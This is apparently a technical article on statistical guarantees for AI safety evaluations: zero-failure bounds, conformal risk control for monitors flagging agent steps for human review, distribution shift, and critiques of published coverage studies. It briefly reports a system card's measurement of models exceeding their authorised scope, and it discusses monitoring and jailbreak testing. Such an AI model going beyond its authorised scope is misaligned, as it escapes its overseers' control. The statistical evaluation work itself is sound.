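A safety test often ends without a single failure. The normal approximation then gives a failure rate of 0% plus or minus 0, but the exact binomial calculation gives a useful upper bound. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of no failures in n independent random prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance equals 5%:

1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n.

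For 300 prompts, the bound is 1.0%. It covers the average failure rate over the population from which the evaluator randomly drew the prompts. The rate for prompts chosen by an attacker may be very different.

The bound is much weaker for any one category. If only ten of the 300 prompts ask about a particular class of poisons and the model fails none of them, the upper bound for that category is 26%. The overall bound doesn't tighten this one, because a category with a thirtieth of the prompts could have a failure rate of almost 30% while the overall rate stayed below 1%.

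If the 300 prompts are split into 30 categories of ten, an evaluator may want bounds that all hold together with 95% confidence. Dividing the 5% chance of error among the categories raises each bound to 47%. Bounding each category's failure rate at 1%, with 95% confidence for each category separately, would take 299 prompts per category, or 8,970 in total, with no failures.

Related prompts raise the overall upper bound too. Suppose the evaluator wrote 30 templates and made ten versions of each. If all versions of a template get the same result, the test has only 30 independent data points, and the upper bound is 9.5%. An imperfect grader also raises the bound. If the grader detects 80% of failures, an upper bound of 1.0% on the detected failure rate becomes about 1.25% for the true rate.

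The meaning of a reported 0% depends on the number of test cases and how they were selected. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its intended scope. It reports that GPT-6 Astra went beyond the authorised target in 0% of cases, compared with 48% for GPT-5.6 Sol without production safeguards. That is a large improvement for any reasonable number of cases. With no failures observed, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the failure rate would be 5.8% for 50 independent cases, 3.0% for 100 and 0.3% for 1,000.

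These bounds apply to cases like those in the test. A change log entry in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) similarly says that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak (a way of getting past the model's safeguards). Jailbreak testers don't draw prompts at random, so the formula cannot turn that finding into a failure rate.

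### Conformal risk control

Safety work often needs a finer measure than hit or miss. Suppose a monitor gives each step of an AI agent's transcript a suspicion score, and a person reviews every step above a threshold. Some transcripts contain several harmful steps, and the evaluator wants to limit the share of them that the person never sees. Conformal risk control extends split conformal prediction from misses to losses such as this share.

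The loss for a transcript, between 0 and 1, is the share of its harmful steps below the threshold. With n calibration transcripts, the evaluator picks the highest threshold for which

(L₁ + … + Lₙ + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where L₁ to Lₙ are the losses at that threshold. The extra 1 stands for the largest possible loss on the next transcript. With 99 calibration transcripts and α = 0.1, the losses can add up to at most 9. If the transcripts are exchangeable, the expected loss on the next one is then at most 10%.

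The proof compares this threshold with one the evaluator could choose if the next transcript's losses were also known, namely the highest threshold with an average loss of at most α over all n + 1 transcripts. Because the transcripts are exchangeable, the next transcript's expected loss at this second threshold is at most α. The evaluator's actual threshold is the same or lower, because the rule assigns the next transcript the maximum possible loss. Lowering the threshold never increases the loss, so the expected loss at the actual threshold is also at most α.

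Angelopoulos and colleagues show that if the loss is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise, the method is exactly split conformal prediction. With 100 calibration tasks and α = 0.1, the rule allows nine misses, so the margin is again the 91st smallest error.

The proof requires a loss that never rises as the setting becomes more cautious. The share of reviewed steps that turn out to be harmless doesn't meet this condition, because lowering the threshold can raise or reduce it. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) proves that for some losses that fail the condition, the method's expected loss can be arbitrarily close to the maximum. The evaluator can restore the guarantee by replacing each loss with the largest value it takes at that setting or any more cautious one, though the resulting threshold may be overly cautious.

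*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this correction with a milder one that adjusts only the average loss curve. The milder version gives a lower curve, but its rule for choosing the threshold lacks the finite-sample correction that the extra 1 supplies. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the proof into two steps. The first shows that a monotonic loss makes the choice of threshold stable when the data change slightly, and the second shows that stability implies control of the expected loss. The second step can therefore also apply to methods that are stable for other reasons.

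Like marginal coverage, the guarantee is an average over calibration sets and new cases. An expected loss of 10% could mean that the reviewer misses a tenth of the harmful steps in every transcript, or all of them in one transcript out of ten. If a fifth of transcripts are long, the reviewer could miss an average of half the harmful steps in those. The evaluator can choose a separate threshold for long transcripts, but this takes as many calibration cases as a separate margin, at least nine for a 10% limit and 99 for a 1% limit.

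## When can past results stand in for the next task or model?

Conformal intervals calibrated on past results have guaranteed coverage for a new case only if the new case is exchangeable with the old ones. An evaluator with 500 scored tasks may want to predict a score on another task from the same benchmark, on an unfamiliar kind of task, or for a model that nobody has trained yet. Each prediction requires a different evaluation unit.

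| Next case | What must be exchangeable | How an evaluator could secure it | Minimum for a 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another item from the benchmark | Items | Split the benchmark at random | 9 items |
| Another task from a known family of similar tasks | Tasks within that family | Split the family at random | 9 tasks in that family |
| A task from a new family | Families | Split the list of families at random | 9 families |
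| A new benchmark | Benchmarks | Draw benchmarks at random from a larger collection | 9 benchmarks |
| A new model | Models | No general method, because models arrive in order | 9 models |

A random split of a fixed benchmark ensures that the calibration tasks are exchangeable with the rest of the benchmark. Calibrating on 100 of 500 tasks can save running the model on the other 400, but the coverage guarantee doesn't extend to tasks that had no chance of being selected for calibration.

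The split must also be random. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from election night, when forecasters use the counties that have reported to predict the rest. Reporting times depend on a county's size and time zone, so the early counties are not a random sample. The same problem arises if an evaluator calibrates on the tasks an AI agent finishes first, because short tasks tend to finish before long ones.

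A new model can score differently on every task, even if the tasks stay the same. To predict its mean score on a benchmark, the evaluator could treat each earlier model as one data point and calibrate on the errors of past forecasts. This can work even if models improve steadily, because the forecasting rule can include the trend. But the newest model's error must be no more likely than any earlier model's to be the largest, and a new training method could easily break that condition.

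### New families of tasks

In the earlier example of ten code repositories, clustering made coverage vary more between calibration sets. With five families of 20 tasks each, average coverage also falls. If all tasks in a family have the same error, the ordinary 90% margin equals the largest of the five family errors. A new family has a one in six chance of having a larger error than all five, so average coverage for its tasks is 83%. Adding more tasks to the same families would not raise it.

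Lee and colleagues replace ordinary exchangeability with hierarchical exchangeability, which requires families to be exchangeable with each other and tasks to be exchangeable within each family. Their method, hierarchical conformal prediction, assigns whole families to either fitting or calibration. With K calibration families, each one gets a weight of 1/(K + 1), divided equally among its tasks. The remaining 1/(K + 1) goes to an infinite error that represents the new family. The margin is the smallest error such that errors of that size or less have a total weight of at least 1 − α.

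The proof applies the rank argument to families. If the evaluator also knew the new family's errors, they could compute the margin from all K + 1 families, and at most a share α of the total weight would lie above it. The new family is equally likely to be any of the K + 1, so the chance that the error on its next task exceeds this margin is at most α. Replacing the unknown errors with an infinite one can only raise the margin, so the bound still holds.

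A finite 90% margin therefore needs at least nine calibration families. With eight, the interval is infinite even if each family has a thousand tasks. When errors in different families are never equal, coverage with K families is at most 1 − α + 2/(K + 1). For a 90% target and 80 families, roughly the number in METR's suite, that limit is 92.5%.

*Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues, 2026) points out that the method is conservative when there are few families. With K families and a coverage target of 1 − α, the margin must cover a weighted share of (1 − α)(K + 1)/K of the calibration errors. For a 90% target, that share is 99% with ten families and 91.1% with 80.

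The guarantee weights every task family equally, whether it has one task or 60, so it applies to the next task from a randomly chosen new family. An evaluator who expects most future work to come from a few large families needs different weights.

Sometimes the evaluator has a few results from the new family, but fewer than the nine needed to calibrate on that family alone. Mallick and colleagues use about half of these results to adjust the predictor to the family and the rest for calibration. They make the same adjustment in each calibration family. Because the new family's results are incomplete, the method assumes it is the same size as a randomly chosen "donor" family and removes the donor from the calibration set. It then treats the errors on the missing tasks as infinite.

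This hardly reduces the number of families needed. If each family has ten tasks and the evaluator has four results from the new family, a finite 90% margin still requires eight other families, including the donor. The main benefit is a predictor better suited to the new family. The method also assumes that a family's size is unrelated to how its tasks behave, which would be false if benchmark designers wrote more variants of the tasks that models found hard.

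### A different mix of easy and hard tasks

In the earlier example, a 20-point margin covered every easy task and half of the hard ones, with hard tasks making up 20% of the suite. If their share rises to 60%, coverage falls from 90% to

0.4 × 100% + 0.6 × 50% = 70%.

The model, the predictor and the errors within each group are all the same as before.

Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, repair this by weighting the calibration errors. Covariate shift means that the features of the tasks have a new distribution, but the distribution of scores for any given features is unchanged. Let w(x) be the probability of features x among new tasks divided by their probability among calibration tasks. If someone showed us all n + 1 tasks without saying which was the new one, each task's chance of being the new one would be proportional to w, instead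 of 1/(n + 1). The evaluator therefore gives calibration task i the weight

w(Xᵢ)/(w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(X)),

where X stands for the features of the new task, and assigns the remaining weight to an infinite error. The margin is again the smallest error at which the weights add up to at least 1 − α.

In the example, w is 0.6/0.2 = 3 for hard tasks and 0.4/0.8 = 0.5 for easy ones. With plenty of calibration data, the margin rises from 20 to 33.3 points. This restores overall coverage to 90%, with 100% on easy tasks and 83% on hard ones. Separate margins for the two groups would still give 90% in each.

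Weighting also makes coverage vary more between calibration sets. Tibshirani and colleagues estimate the effective sample size with a standard rule of thumb, dividing the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. For 80 easy and 20 hard calibration tasks, this is 100²/200, so the 100 weighted tasks are equivalent to about 50 unweighted ones.

They tested the method on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wing sections. Ordinary 90% intervals covered 90.2% of outcomes on a random test set, but 82.2% on a test set whose mix of features they had deliberately changed. Using the true weights raised coverage to 90.8%. They also trained a classifier to tell calibration cases from new ones by their features alone, and the weights estimated from it gave 91.0% coverage. An evaluator could estimate weights this way without scoring any new tasks, but would need many of them.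 The data had only five features, and weights are harder to estimate when there are more.

Errors in the weights can reduce coverage. Suppose the evaluator expects 40% of the new tasks to be hard when the true figure is 60%. The margin is then 30 points and coverage is 85%. A general bound by Lei and Candès limits the loss of coverage to half the average absolute error in w, which guarantees only 70% coverage in this example.

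Bhattacharyya and Barber (2024), in *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction*, prove a much stronger result for cases where only the shares of a fixed list of groups change. If group k will make up a share q_k of the new tasks and has n_k calibration tasks, the evaluator divides a total weight of q_k equally among that group's errors. Coverage is then at least

1 − α − max(q_k/n_k),

where the maximum is over groups with at least one calibration task. For 80 easy and 20 hard tasks, the largest ratio is 0.6/20, so coverage is at least 87%. The evaluator must know the new shares but doesn't need to know which group each new task belongs to. Estimating the shares from m new tasks adds at most 1/(m + 1) to the loss, or about 2 points for 50 tasks.

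This method can use groups that are too small to have their own margins. But it treats errors as infinite in any group with no calibration tasks, so if such groups make up more than 10% of the new tasks, every 90% interval is infinite. More generally, no weighting can show how a model does on week-long projects if the calibration set has none.

Both methods also fail if scores change within a group. Suppose the new hard tasks have errors of up to 60 points instead of 40. The reweighted margin of 33.3 points then covers only 56% of the hard tasks, and overall coverage is 73%. A new model can cause this kind of change, and it would not be visible in the features of the tasks.

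### How much coverage a violation can cost

Barber and colleagues bound the loss of coverage without assuming covariate shift or any other particular kind of change. The evaluator chooses a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 for each calibration task in advance, with larger weights for tasks that seem more like the next one. The method is otherwise the same as before, with the new task's infinite error given a weight of 1. Writing vᵢ for wᵢ/(w₁ + … + wₙ + 1), they prove that

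coverage ≥ 1 − α − (v₁d₁ + … + vₙdₙ).

The term dᵢ measures how much the distribution of the whole list of n + 1 errors changes when calibration task i and the new task trade places. It is the total variation distance between the distributions before and after the swap, meaning the largest difference in the probability of any event. This distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Under exchangeability every dᵢ is 0, and the full 90% guarantee holds whatever weights the evaluator chose.

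If the errors are independent, dᵢ is at most 2t − t², where t is the total variation distance between the error distributions of task i and the new task. When the share of hard tasks rises from 20% to 60%, the chance of an error above 10 points rises from 15% to 45%, so t is 0.3 and dᵢ is at most 0.51. With equal weights and 100 calibration tasks, the bound guarantees only about 40% coverage, although actual coverage is 70%. A simpler argument guarantees 60% if the calibration tasks are independent draws from one distribution and the new task is independent of them, because changing the new task's distribution can then reduce coverage by at most t.

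The bound is more useful for gradual change. Suppose the distribution moves by at most ε, in total variation distance, with each new task. If a task's weight is multiplied by ρ for each step into the past, the loss of coverage is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ). For ε = 0.001, this is 20 percentage points with ρ = 0.99 and 4 points with ρ = 0.95. A smaller ρ gives past results less total weight, and at ρ = 0.9 or below the weights add up to less than 9, so a 90% interval is infinite.

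After a sudden change, such as the release of a new model, the loss in coverage is at most ρ^k once the evaluator has k results from after the change. With ρ = 0.95, this limit is 4.6 percentage points after 60 results. Before the first result, the bound allows coverage to be zero.

Barber and colleagues tried the method on Australian electricity data from 1996 to 1999, with a coverage target of 90%. Ordinary conformal intervals covered 85.2% of outcomes, and weighted ones covered 89.0%. When they shuffled the data, the ordinary intervals covered 89.9%, which is good evidence that the original order caused the lower coverage.

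The evaluator usually can't compute the distances dᵢ, so the bound depends on a judgement about how fast things change. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that if the new case does not resemble past data at all, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

### Adjusting the intervals as results arrive

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced, requires no judgement about the rate of change. After each outcome, the evaluator updates the miscoverage level for the next interval by the rule

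α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if interval t missed and 0 otherwise, and γ is a step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, a miss lowers the level by 0.0045, which makes the next interval wider or leaves it unchanged. A hit raises the level by 0.0005, so nine hits cancel one miss.

The method needs no assumption about the data, because α_t can never move far outside the range from 0 to 1. Below 0 the interval is infinite and cannot miss, so the level goes back up. Above 1 the interval is empty and always misses, so the level comes back down. Adding up the updates over T steps then shows that the observed miss rate differs from α by at most

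(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(Tγ).

With a starting level of 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the value in Gibbs and Candès's experiments, this bound is 181/T. Guaranteeing a miss rate within 5 percentage points of 10% therefore takes 3,620 steps. That is feasible for daily stock prices, which Gibbs and Candès used to test the method. If each step is a model release and there are 20 releases a year, those steps would take 181 years. A step size of 0.1 would reduce the requirement to 200 steps, but a single miss would then lower the level from 0.1 to 0.01, and the next interval would be infinite if there were fewer than 99 calibration cases.

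Even a perfect long-run average wouldn't show whether the intervals will hold for the next release. Suppose a company releases a new model after every 100 tasks, and the intervals miss the first ten tasks after each release and no others. The miss rate is exactly 10%, but the intervals fail on every task just when people know least about the model. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Time Series Forecasting* (2025) explains that the guarantee also depends on learning the true outcome after each prediction. An evaluator deciding whether to release a model doesn't yet have those outcomes.

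Gibbs and Candès also proved a result about coverage over shorter periods, but only under extra assumptions. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) lists three of these, including a known amount of change and a prediction model that is never refitted. It says none can reasonably be expected to hold in practice, and gives a bound for a modified method that needs none of them.

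### Leaked tasks, filtered tasks and attackers

Contamination means a model saw some of the test tasks during training. Suppose it memorised half of the calibration tasks, and the evaluator's rule predicts its scores on those tasks perfectly. Half of the calibration errors are then zero, so the 90th percentile of all errors is only the 80th percentile of errors on unseen tasks. Coverage on new tasks is therefore 80%, the lowest the α/p bound allows for a group that makes up half of the tasks. A random split of the benchmark would not reveal the problem, because both halves contain leaked tasks.

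Contamination can also make the intervals too wide. If the model scores 100 on tasks whose answers it has memorised, but the rule predicts 40, the calibration errors are larger than they would be on new tasks. One remedy is to calibrate only on tasks written after the model's training data ends, which the evaluator can identify without looking at the errors.

Benchmark designers often keep the tasks that current models fail. Suppose a designer runs a model once on tasks it passes half the time, and keeps only the tasks it fails. A rule that predicts "fail" has no errors on these runs, so with nine or more tasks the 90% prediction set contains only "fail". If the same model tries the tasks again, it passes half of them, so coverage is 50%. Weighting by features cannot correct this, because the designer selected the tasks by their outcomes.

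Fresh runs on the kept tasks solve the problem for that benchmark. They also provide calibration data for later tasks, but only if the designer chooses those tasks in the same way and filters them with the same model.

Attackers search for inputs that make a model misbehave, and their next attempt can depend on earlier results. *Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) distinguishes ordinary covariate shift, where the new distribution is fixed in advance, from feedback covariate shift, where it depends on the data already collected. Weighted methods exist for feedback shift too, but they require the probability that the selection process would choose each input. An evaluator may know this for their own search algorithm, but not for an attacker.

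A low average failure rate also offers little protection against repeated attempts. If a model fails on 0.5% of random prompts, someone who tries 1,000 independent random prompts has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one failure. A skilled attacker would probably need fewer attempts.

The evaluator could instead treat each whole attack as one unit. If nine or more attackers each had a week to break the model's safeguards, the evaluator could calibrate a 90% interval for how many failures the next attacker would find. The guarantee would apply to an attacker from the same pool with the same time and tools, but not to one who had read about the earlier attacks.

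### Calibrating along the axis of extrapolation

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's loss, a measure of its prediction error, from quantities such as its size and the amount of training data. Researchers fit the formula to cheap training runs and use it to forecast expensive ones, so the new run differs from the old ones by design. Bryant and Liu (2026) try to give such forecasts conformal intervals in *Practical Scaling Laws*. They argue that the calibration errors should also come from extrapolations, since conformal prediction requires exchangeability.

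They sort the training runs by the quantity they want to extrapolate, such as computing power, and fit the formula to the lowest 40%. They then predict the loss of every run above the cut and record the errors as differences in logarithms. They move the cut up by 5% and repeat this until it passes 85%. They compute the 90% interval from all the recorded errors combined, allowing a 5% miss rate on each side.

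This is better than calibrating on a random split. On a set of small language models trained on children's stories, the typical error of Bryant and Liu's formula was 0.076 on randomly held-out runs but 0.183 on the runs that used the most computing power, so intervals based on the random split would have been much too narrow for the largest runs. On another set of language models, the difference went the other way, with errors of 0.130 for the random split and 0.060 for the largest runs.

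However, the procedure doesn't guarantee exchangeability. The new run lies beyond all the calibration runs, and the sampling doesn't make its error equally likely to take each rank among theirs. The intervals have the right coverage only if the errors of future extrapolations resemble those of past ones, which could fail if the loss began to follow a different curve at larger scales. Errors from shorter extrapolations may also be too small to set intervals for longer ones. In one test, Bryant and Liu predict seven runs with 1.7 to 5.4 times as much computing power as the largest run used for fitting.

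Many of the recorded errors also come from the same runs. With 200 training runs, the ten cuts produce about 750 errors from 120 different runs, and the largest runs appear up to ten times. The errors for one run are related because successive fits share most of their data. The usual formula treats all 750 errors as independent, so it greatly overstates the amount of evidence. However, the final fit uses all the runs and may be more accurate than the earlier fits, which would raise coverage.

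Testing the intervals on a few large runs cannot settle the question. If misses are independent, intervals with a true coverage of 80% would still contain all seven of those outcomes 21% of the time.

Exchangeability would be easier to defend if the evaluator treated each set of training runs as one unit, extrapolating by the same factor in every set and recording one error per set. Bryant and Liu use nine sets, just enough for a 90% interval, so the margin would equal the largest of the nine errors. But the sets range from image classifiers and physics simulations to large language models, and the margin would be valid for the next language model only if that model's error were as likely as any of the other nine to be the largest.

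## What have published AI evaluations found about coverage in subgroups?

Several recent studies put conformal intervals around AI scores, and two of them report coverage within named groups. In a study that forecasts AI agents' scores, coverage was well below target for the agents whose scores are hardest to forecast. In a study of automated judges, coverage was above target in every difficulty group, but most of the intervals included the whole rating scale.

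### Agents whose scores are hard to forecast

*Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification for Continuous AI Agent Evaluation* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) forecasts the scores of 50 AI agents with a system called AgentPulse, which updates the scores every hour. An agent's score is a weighted average of its benchmark results (35%), its adoption, such as downloads and GitHub stars (25%), the tone of online comments about it (20%) and the activity around its software project (20%). The intervals therefore cover an agent's composite score some hours later. That score can rise because the agent became more popular, and it is weak evidence of how the agent will do on its next task.

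The forecast moves the current score slightly towards the average, by about 7% of the gap for a forecast 24 hours ahead. Gao and colleagues set the margin from the absolute errors in 30% of the scoring history, with a coverage target of 80%. At 24 hours, the intervals had an average width of 0.098 on a scale from 0 to 1 and covered 81% of the scores. At 72 hours, they were twice as wide and covered 79%.

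Gao and colleagues looked for uneven coverage by dividing the agents according to how much the tone of comments differed between online platforms. They called the 35 agents with little disagreement stable and the other 15 volatile. With one margin for everyone, coverage for the volatile agents averaged 64.6%, and 11 of the 15 were below 75%. Mondrian calibration, which gives each group its own margin, raised the average to 80.4% and left two below 75%, but it made the volatile agents' intervals 22% wider on average. Coverage for the stable agents was 80% with either method.

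These figures conflict with others in the same paper. If 35 agents average 80% and 15 average 64.6%, all 50 average about 75%, but Gao and colleagues report 80.4%. They count five volatile agents with coverage below 75% in one place and 11 in another. They also say coverage for volatile agents falls to 68% for forecasts 72 hours ahead, which is higher than the 64.6% average.

The conflict affects what the result means. If the overall average was 80.4%, the stable agents' coverage would have to be about 87%. A single margin usually has this effect, and separate margins should then have lowered their coverage to about 80%. If their coverage was already 80% with the single margin, the pooled intervals missed their overall target by 5 points, which differences in difficulty can't cause when the data are exchangeable.

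On either reading, the volatile agents had too little coverage. A shortfall of 15 points is plausible, since under the α/p bound, pooled 80% intervals could miss up to two-thirds of the scores in a group that makes up 30% of the cases. The exact size of the improvement is less certain.

Even with separate margins, the guarantee would apply only to average coverage across the volatile agents, so two of them could stay below 75%, as they did, without contradicting it. The guarantee also requires that the boundary between the groups not depend on the calibration errors. Gao and colleagues set it at a standard deviation of 0.04 between platforms and don't explain why.

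### Hourly scores and new releases

The guarantee also requires exchangeable errors, which hourly forecasts do not produce. Two 24-hour forecasts made an hour apart overlap by 23 hours. If the score changed by independent amounts of similar size each hour, and the forecast were the current score, the two errors would have a correlation of 23/24, about 0.96. A month of hourly forecasts would then give 720 errors but only about 30 separate days of evidence.

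If an evaluator splits such a series at random, the calibration set will contain almost identical neighbours of each test hour, so coverage will look good even if the intervals would fail next month. Splitting by date tests forecasting, but the rank argument no longer applies, because later errors may differ from earlier ones. Gao and colleagues report using 70% of the data for training and 30% for calibration, but not whether they split by date.

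They don't describe a separate test period either. If they had measured coverage on the calibration errors, it would have been almost exactly 80% in every group with its own margin, because of how the method chooses the margin. The reported values range from 79% to 83% across forecast lengths, which suggests they used other data.

A new release can change an agent's score abruptly. To handle this, Gao and colleagues use adaptive conformal inference, which widens the intervals when scores fall outside them. Around a release of the coding tool Windsurf, the intervals widened by 35% within six hours and returned to normal over the next 48 hours. In quiet periods, they were 8% wider than ordinary conformal intervals.

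The method can widen its intervals only after the first misses. The outcome of a 24-hour forecast arrives a day later, so in the hours after a release the method is still using outcomes from forecasts made before it. The widening helps with later forecasts but comes too late for the first ones. The 35% is a change in interval width and doesn't measure how many of the scores after the release fell inside the wider intervals.

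### Pairs of agents that the system chooses to rank

A decision rule can also create a subgroup. AgentPulse computes an 80% interval for the score difference in each of the 1,225 pairs of agents, and ranks a pair only if its interval excludes zero. This rule selected 847 pairs, or 69%. Gao and colleagues state that the chance of a wrong order among the ranked pairs is at most 20%.

With average coverage alone, the chance of a wrong order among ranked pairs could be as high as 0.20/0.69, or 29%, by the α/p bound. Gao and colleagues also apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for testing many hypotheses at once, to limit the share of wrong orders among ranked pairs directly. It reduced the number of ranked pairs to 612. Its guarantee relies on assumptions about how the tests depend on each other, which matter here because each agent appears in 49 pairs.

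### Automated judges on text

Many evaluators now use a language model as a judge to grade other models' output. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (Sheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) puts an interval around the grade for each text, which should contain the rating that people gave that text. The method uses the probabilities that the judge assigns to each rating from 1 to 5 as features.

Sheng and colleagues tested several conformal methods with a 90% coverage target and three judge models, and averaged the results over 30 random splits into a calibration half and a test half. One collection contained 1,600 summaries, which three people had rated for consistency, coherence, fluency and relevance. Each quality was calibrated separately. Their preferred method, R2CCP, estimates the whole distribution of the human rating. It covered between 89% and 91% of the ratings for every quality and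 judge, but the interval widths differed greatly. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, the average interval was 0.69 points wide for consistency and 2.62 for coherence.

Coverage was lower on four sets of reasoning problems with about 200 answers each. R2CCP covered 84% to 88% of the ratings, and conditional histogram regression covered 69% to 82%. Sheng and colleagues suggest that the small number of answers led to poor calibration.

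A small calibration set alone can't explain this, because it doesn't lower average coverage. With 100 calibration answers and 100 test answers, the average over 30 random splits should be within about 1.5 points of its expected value. On the same four sets, conformalized quantile regression had 95% to 97% coverage.

A more likely explanation is that the fitting and the calibration used the same answers. Sheng and colleagues describe only a calibration half and a test half, but R2CCP also needs data to fit a neural network. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, which follows their protocol for judges of images, reports training the network on the calibration set. Reusing the answers would make the calibration errors misleadingly small, especially with few examples, and the margin too narrow. It would also explain why Sheng and colleagues found higher average coverage with larger calibration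 sets. However, some conformal software divides the data again internally, so the cause may differ between methods.

*Robust Conformal Consensus* (Liu, 2026) avoids this problem. It uses 40% of the data to build an interval for each of several judges, then combines the intervals by taking weighted averages of the lower ends and the upper ends separately. It calibrates the combined interval on another 10% and tests it on the remaining half. If the weights are fixed beforehand, the rank argument applies to the final calibration, even if the individual judges' intervals were much too narrow.

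With 200 answers, the final calibration uses only about 20, so the plain 90th percentile of the errors would give average coverage of 18/21, or 85.7%. Liu uses the correct rank in the proof but describes the method with the plain percentile. The proof establishes only average coverage over all the texts.

Intervals calibrated on one collection also had poor coverage on a similar one. When Sheng and colleagues calibrated on ordinary summaries and tested on summaries of dialogues, or the reverse, coverage fell short of 90% in most settings. The judges graded the same four qualities in both collections, but texts from one were not exchangeable with texts from the other.

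### Why rounding raises coverage

People give ratings from a fixed list, but a conformal interval can end anywhere, so Sheng and colleagues move each end to a possible rating. If ratings are whole numbers, the interval from 2.2 to 3.9 contains only the rating 3. Moving the ends outward to 2 and 4 adds two ratings, although the width grows only from 1.7 to 2. Moving a lower end inward from 2.6 to 3 removes no ratings, because none lies between those values.

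Rounding can therefore raise coverage without making intervals wider on average. When GPT-4o mini judged the coherence of summaries, rounding raised coverage from 89.6% to 92.8%, and the average width stayed at 2.62. The possible ratings were a third of a point apart because each was the average of three people's ratings.

Rounding has a larger effect when the possible ratings are further apart. In *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, one person gave each answer a whole number from 1 to 5. Rounding raised coverage from 90.0% to 98.1% and the average interval width from 3.05 to 3.60. The paper's formula moves both ends of the interval inward, which could not have increased either figure, so the researchers must have moved at least some ends outward.

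Coverage of 98% with a 90% target means the intervals are wider than they need to be. The method sets a margin that covers 90% of ratings without rounding, and rounding then raises coverage. An evaluator could instead calibrate the rounded intervals, using as the nonconformity score the smallest margin at which the rounded interval contains the person's rating. Coverage could still exceed 90%, because a slightly larger margin can add a whole rating to many intervals at once.

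### Easy and hard visual tasks

The same study provides the most direct comparison of easy and hard tasks for an AI judge. LLaVA-Critic-7B, a model trained to grade answers about images, judged 5,717 answers from 14 data sets, which include questions about charts, mathematical diagrams and everyday photographs. The researchers sorted the data sets into three groups by the width of their intervals in a pilot run, then compared one pooled calibration with a separate calibration for each group. The table gives the rounded results for a 90% coverage target.

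| Group | Share of answers | Pooled: coverage | Pooled: width | Separate: coverage | Separate: width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 99.0% | 3.55 | 97.5% | 2.96 |
| Medium | 42% | 99.1% | 3.60 | 98.7% | 3.49 |
| Hard | 33% | 96.7% | 3.63 | 98.2% | 3.78 |

As expected, separate calibration made intervals for easy tasks 17% narrower and raised coverage on hard tasks by 1.5 points. But coverage on hard tasks was already well above 90%, so there was no failure to correct. The comparison doesn't show whether coverage on hard tasks was below 90% before rounding, where a failure would be easiest to see.

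The intervals also contain little information. On a scale from 1 to 5, 69% of the rounded intervals were more than 3 points wide. Since their ends are whole numbers, these intervals must cover the whole scale and can't miss. All the misses, about 1.9% of answers, therefore come from the other 31% of intervals, where coverage is about 94%. An evaluator who saw only the overall coverage of 98% would overestimate how reliable the informative intervals are.

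Part of the width probably comes from the human ratings. On 8,726 image captions with ratings averaged across several people, the same judge and method gave intervals averaging 0.68 wide before rounding, compared with 3.05 for the 14 data sets, with coverage of about 90% in both cases. Averaging removes some of the disagreement between people, but captions may also be easier to rate, and this comparison can't separate the two causes. The judges in these studies date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may give narrower intervals.

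### Answers that people rated lowest

Coverage differed much more when the researchers grouped answers by the human rating. These figures come from the pooled calibration.

| Human rating | Test answers | Coverage before rounding | Coverage after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (poor) | 334 | 53.0% | 88.9% |
| 2 | 360 | 86.9% | 100% |
| 3 | 637 | 99.7% | 100% |
| 4 | 880 | 98.2% | 100% |
| 5 (excellent) | 648 | 92.4% | 99.2% |

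Before rounding, the answers with the lowest rating made up 12% of the total but 58% of the misses. The judge rated them 1.67 points too high on average, so their intervals were often too high. This would be a serious problem for anyone using the judge to screen out bad answers. Rounding hides most of the problem by extending nearly all the intervals down to 1.

However, the human rating is the outcome that the interval should contain, so low coverage in this group doesn't prove that the intervals fail for any recognisable kind of answer. The same applies to tasks grouped by whether a model failed them.

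If the lowest ratings matter most, label-conditional calibration could guarantee coverage for the answers that received them. A calibration half of this data set contains more than 300 answers that people rated 1, which is plenty for a 90% guarantee.

The paper also reports coverage by the size of the judge's error. The rounded intervals contained the true rating in 97.8% of the cases where the judge was wrong, which the paper presents as the intervals recovering the judge's errors. A figure this high is unsurprising, because more than two-thirds of the intervals contain every possible rating. When the judge was wrong by the maximum of 4 points, the intervals contained the true rating 43% of the time.

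### Predicted benchmark scores

Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, predict a model's score on a whole benchmark. They collected public results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks in a table where each cell is one data point, a single model's score on a single benchmark. The results filled 2,604 of the 11,172 cells. Their system, BenchPress, predicts an empty cell from the model's average, the benchmark's average and two further factors that describe which kinds of benchmark suit the model.

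When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid half of each model's known scores, the median error in predicting them was 4.6 points. A 90% interval must also cover most of the errors above the median, so it would need a margin of about 11 points on each side if the errors were normally distributed. Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe the errors as heavy-tailed, meaning that very large ones are more common than in a normal distribution, so the margin would probably have to be larger.

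The 90% conformal intervals use signals that are available before anyone runs the benchmark, including how many scores the model and the benchmark already have, whether the score table contains similar models and benchmarks, and how much several prediction methods disagree. This resembles scaling intervals by estimated difficulty, so coverage on hard model-benchmark pairs depends on how well the signals identify them.

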